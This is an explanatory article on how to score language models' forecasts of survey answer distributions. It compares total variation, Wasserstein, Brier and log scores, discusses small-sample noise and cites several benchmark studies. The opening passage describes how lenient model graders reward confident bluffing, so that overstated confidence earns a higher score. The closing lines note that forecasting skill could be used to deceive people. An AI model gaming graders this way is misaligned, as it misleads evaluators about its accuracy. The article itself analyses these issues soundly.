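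Both methods reward a model for predicting the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use language models to grade at least some answers, and these graders sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct. If a grader accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has a 55% chance of passing, so the model gets the highest expected score by reporting a confidence of 0.55. Damani and colleagues reduced this problem in mathematics by keeping only questions with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Essays and medical explanations can't be checked this way, and they can be partly right, which neither method yet covers.

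## Can a score show whether a language model predicts how people answer?

A language model can forecast how a group of people will answer a survey question, for example 12% "a lot", 43% "a little" and 45% "not at all". Researchers want such forecasts because real surveys are expensive, especially surveys of small groups. An evaluator can test a forecast by comparing its probabilities with people's answers, much as an alignment monitor compares a robot model's predictions with what happens. Most studies measure the forecast's distance from the group's recorded answers, and few use a proper score. Researchers often call a small distance "alignment", which here too means that the distributions match, not the goals.

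### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt lists options A to D, the evaluator can take the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to add up to 1. The evaluator can also have the model answer many times, perhaps as a different imagined person each time, and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option.

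These methods can give very different results. The percentages a model states describe the group, and they need not match the probabilities it uses to pick its own answer letter. Training a model to give helpful answers also tends to concentrate those probabilities on one or two options.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models a biased coin's probability of heads and asked for a toss. The models' token probabilities were far from the probability they had been given. The models did much better when they stated the probabilities or wrote out a string of 30 tosses.

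The same problem occurs with survey questions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gave models the target percentages for each option and drew 250 answers to each question. On international opinion questions, the median excess total variation (a distance defined below) was 0.26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B. Special training reduced the smaller model's median to 0.03, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

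### Measuring the match

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and it runs from 0 to 1. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) gives an example from a US Pew Research Center survey about worry over paying bills. In the population, 34% answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the shares were 12%, 43% and 45%. The total variation is (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19)/2 = 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers to match the population.

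Total variation ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that predicts "a fair amount" gets the same distance as one that predicts "not at all". The 1-Wasserstein distance also depends on how many steps each changed answer has to move. In the bills example it is 0.41 steps, or 0.205 after dividing by the two steps between the ends of the scale.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses this distance on OpinionQA, a dataset that started much of this work and contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. The paper compares the token probabilities of nine models with the answers of 60 US groups. Every group was closer to the general population than any of the models was. The paper reports 1 minus the distance, but the figures here are converted to the distance itself, so lower means closer. OpenAI's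 text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, was 0.295 from political moderates on average, while the small untuned model ada was 0.178 away. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option.

Telling a model which group to imitate made its answers match that group's slightly better. Even this small gain is overstated, because Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompts and counted the best match on each question. Choosing the best prompt that way requires already having the survey results.

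Meister and colleagues used total variation instead, and asked models to imitate groups in three datasets: OpinionQA, a set of international surveys, and a new survey of how likely people were to read 235 books. Here is the average distance for three of their models:

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
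| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability scored 0.363. An evaluator who looked only at token probabilities would therefore have concluded that GPT-4 predicted these groups' answers worse than a uniform guess. On the two datasets that crowd workers also attempted, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, better than the workers' 0.250. Meister and colleagues don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think.

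The broadest benchmark is SimBench, in which Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets covering opinions, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas, and tested 45 models. They used stated percentages for models trained to follow instructions and token probabilities for the rest. Their headline score is 100 × (1 − the model's total variation divided by the uniform forecast's average for that dataset), so higher is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8. In plain total variation, it scored 0.191 against 0.348 for the uniform forecast. Ten models did worse than uniform. (The paper takes 40.8 to mean that the best forecasts are closer to uniform than to the human answers, but the score doesn't measure how far the model is from uniform.)

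Instruction training improved forecasts by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. Larger models did better, and scores correlated closely with results on a test of academic knowledge. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested newer, much stronger models on 15 social science studies held out from training. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all had larger distribution errors than an untuned Qwen model. In one study, each of the three gave answers with no variation in a pair of conditions. Chiron, the paper's own model tuned on human behaviour, had an error of 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the others. The developer was testing its own system, but the lack of variation in the other three models' answers fits SimBench's results on divided questions.

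A model's forecast can also be close to a group's answers simply because both are nearly uniform. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any flat forecast would have matched them. This may also explain why ada did so well on OpinionQA. Reporting the uniform forecast's distance for each group, not just on average, would reveal such cases.

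### What can 20 respondents show?

Calculating the distance between a model's predictions and a population's answers requires the population's distribution, but the evaluator has only a sample. This matters most for groups defined by several traits, because the sample may include few of their members. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that one wave of a large US panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, and they include subgroups with as few as 20 respondents.

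Suppose the high earners' true shares on the bills question are exactly 12%, 43% and 45%, and the evaluator has answers from 20 of them. An income-aware model predicts those shares perfectly. An income-blind model predicts the whole population's 34%, 40% and 26%. Averaged over all the samples of 20 that could turn up, the results are:

| Measure | Income-aware model | Income-blind model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
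| Total variation from the true shares | 0 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Total variation from 20 respondents | 0.118 | 0.252 | 0.134 |
| Squared distance from the true shares | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Squared distance from 20 respondents | 0.030 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Full Brier loss per respondent | 0.598 | 0.684 | 0.085 |

Even a perfect forecast has an average total variation of 0.118 from the answers of 20 people, because a sample that small almost never divides exactly as its group does. Sampling a model's answers has the same effect. Meister and colleagues found that 30 answers drawn from the true distribution differed from it by 0.115 on average.

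Noise adds much less to the income-blind model's distance, only 0.032, so the gap between the models shrinks by more than a third. Subtracting the same allowance for noise from both distances doesn't restore the gap. If the allowance is 0.118, the perfect model correctly gets zero, but the income-blind model gets 0.134 instead of 0.22. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of image generators, makes this kind of correction and acknowledges that it reduces the bias without removing it.

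Small samples can make a wrong forecast look better than the right one. If 3% of a group would answer "yes", more than half of all samples of 20 people include no one who would. The average total variation distance from the sample is 0.030 for a forecast of 0% and 0.033 for the correct forecast of 3%. With a single respondent, total variation is 1 minus the probability given to their answer, which is the improper linear score. The Wasserstein distance from a single answer is also improper, because the forecast with the lowest expected distance puts all its probability on the median option.

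Hu and colleagues avoid most of this noise by requiring at least 300 people per group in most of their datasets, and they leave out groups defined by more than one trait. But two of the datasets allow groups as small as 10. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question and ten of its members answer, a perfect forecast of 0.5 still differs from the share who say yes by 0.123 on average.

The evaluator can instead compute a Brier loss for each respondent's answer and average the losses. This doesn't require estimating the group's shares, and the expected gap between the models is 0.085 however few people answer. The squared distance equals that average minus the entropy of the data, so the gap is the same.

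However, the loss includes the group's own disagreement, or entropy, which makes up 0.598 of the income-blind model's loss of 0.684. The useful number is therefore the difference between a model's loss and a baseline's loss on the same answers.

An unbiased estimate from 20 people is still rough. The difference between these two models' losses on one respondent has a range of 0.82, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.25. Reducing the half-width to 0.085 takes about 170 respondents.

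### Studies that score individual answers

Proper scores are still rare in this field, though at least two papers from 2026 use them to grade forecasts of individual people's answers.

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scores forecasts of 100 people's answers with the ranked probability score, a version of the CRPS for ordered options. This score adds up the squared gaps between cumulative probabilities, while the Wasserstein distance adds up the absolute gaps. It therefore respects the order of the options, and it is also strictly proper. The baseline forecast is the answer frequencies of 163 other people. The paper also reports a log score, after mixing 1% of the uniform distribution into every forecast to keep the score finite. The mixing slightly rewards exaggeration. On a five-point question, someone who believes an answer has a probability of 0.90 does best by reporting about 0.907.

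*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) shows why it helps to score predictions about both individuals and groups. For individuals, the language models at best tied simple statistical baselines on log and Brier loss, and usually did worse. They looked much better at the group level. On the World Values Survey, an international poll, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was about 0.04 when the models stated percentages, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 when they gave single answers.

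The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses it instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it can't exceed 1 (with logarithms to base 2), even if a model gives zero probability to an option that people chose. But it isn't a proper score for individual answers. Measured against one person's answer, it is a local score, and with three or more options only the log score is both local and strictly proper.

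A tie with the baseline can be the best possible result for a model that only claims to predict the group. If the baseline is the true share of the group that gives each answer, no forecast that treats all members alike can expect to beat it. A company that wants to know what a particular customer will say needs a model that beats this baseline.

### Predicting values and having them

A score can support the claim that a model predicts a group's answers, at least for the kinds of question and group tested. The best evidence would be stated percentages that score better than a sensible baseline on new respondents. Even then, success on broad groups may not carry over to narrower ones. For each persona with two traits, such as Black and Republican, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the model's errors more closely matched the sum of its errors for the two traits or its errors for just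 one. For GPT-4o-mini, one trait was the closer match in 78.4% of cases. In synthetic tests, the figure was 40.3% for a model that combined both traits and 84.3% for one that ignored a trait. Results were similar for seven other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and for all three ways of obtaining a distribution. Real subgroups' opinions were close to the sum of the two traits' effects.

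The claim that a model's own answers resemble a group's needs different evidence, namely the answers the model gives when it isn't asked to play a part. Even when Liu and colleagues asked three models to answer as members of a group, on 37% of questions the option with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one the model would have picked. They propose mixing the two distributions. On average over six models, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the total variation distance to people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture seems less useful than reporting the two distributions separately, because it predicts the group less accurately and still doesn't match what the model does. It is also unclear whether multiple-choice answers match the opinions a model expresses in ordinary conversation, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge.

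Neither result shows that a model acts on good values. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching some groups' opinions would mean matching racist views, and they don't regard models as having opinions of their own. To forecast a survey on manipulation well, a model has to give realistic probabilities to answers that endorse manipulation. The best models in SimBench often did worse than a uniform forecast on such a survey, possibly because their training discourages those answers. A model that learned to forecast those answers well would know more about people, but its score would be the same whether it used that knowledge to help people or to deceive them.
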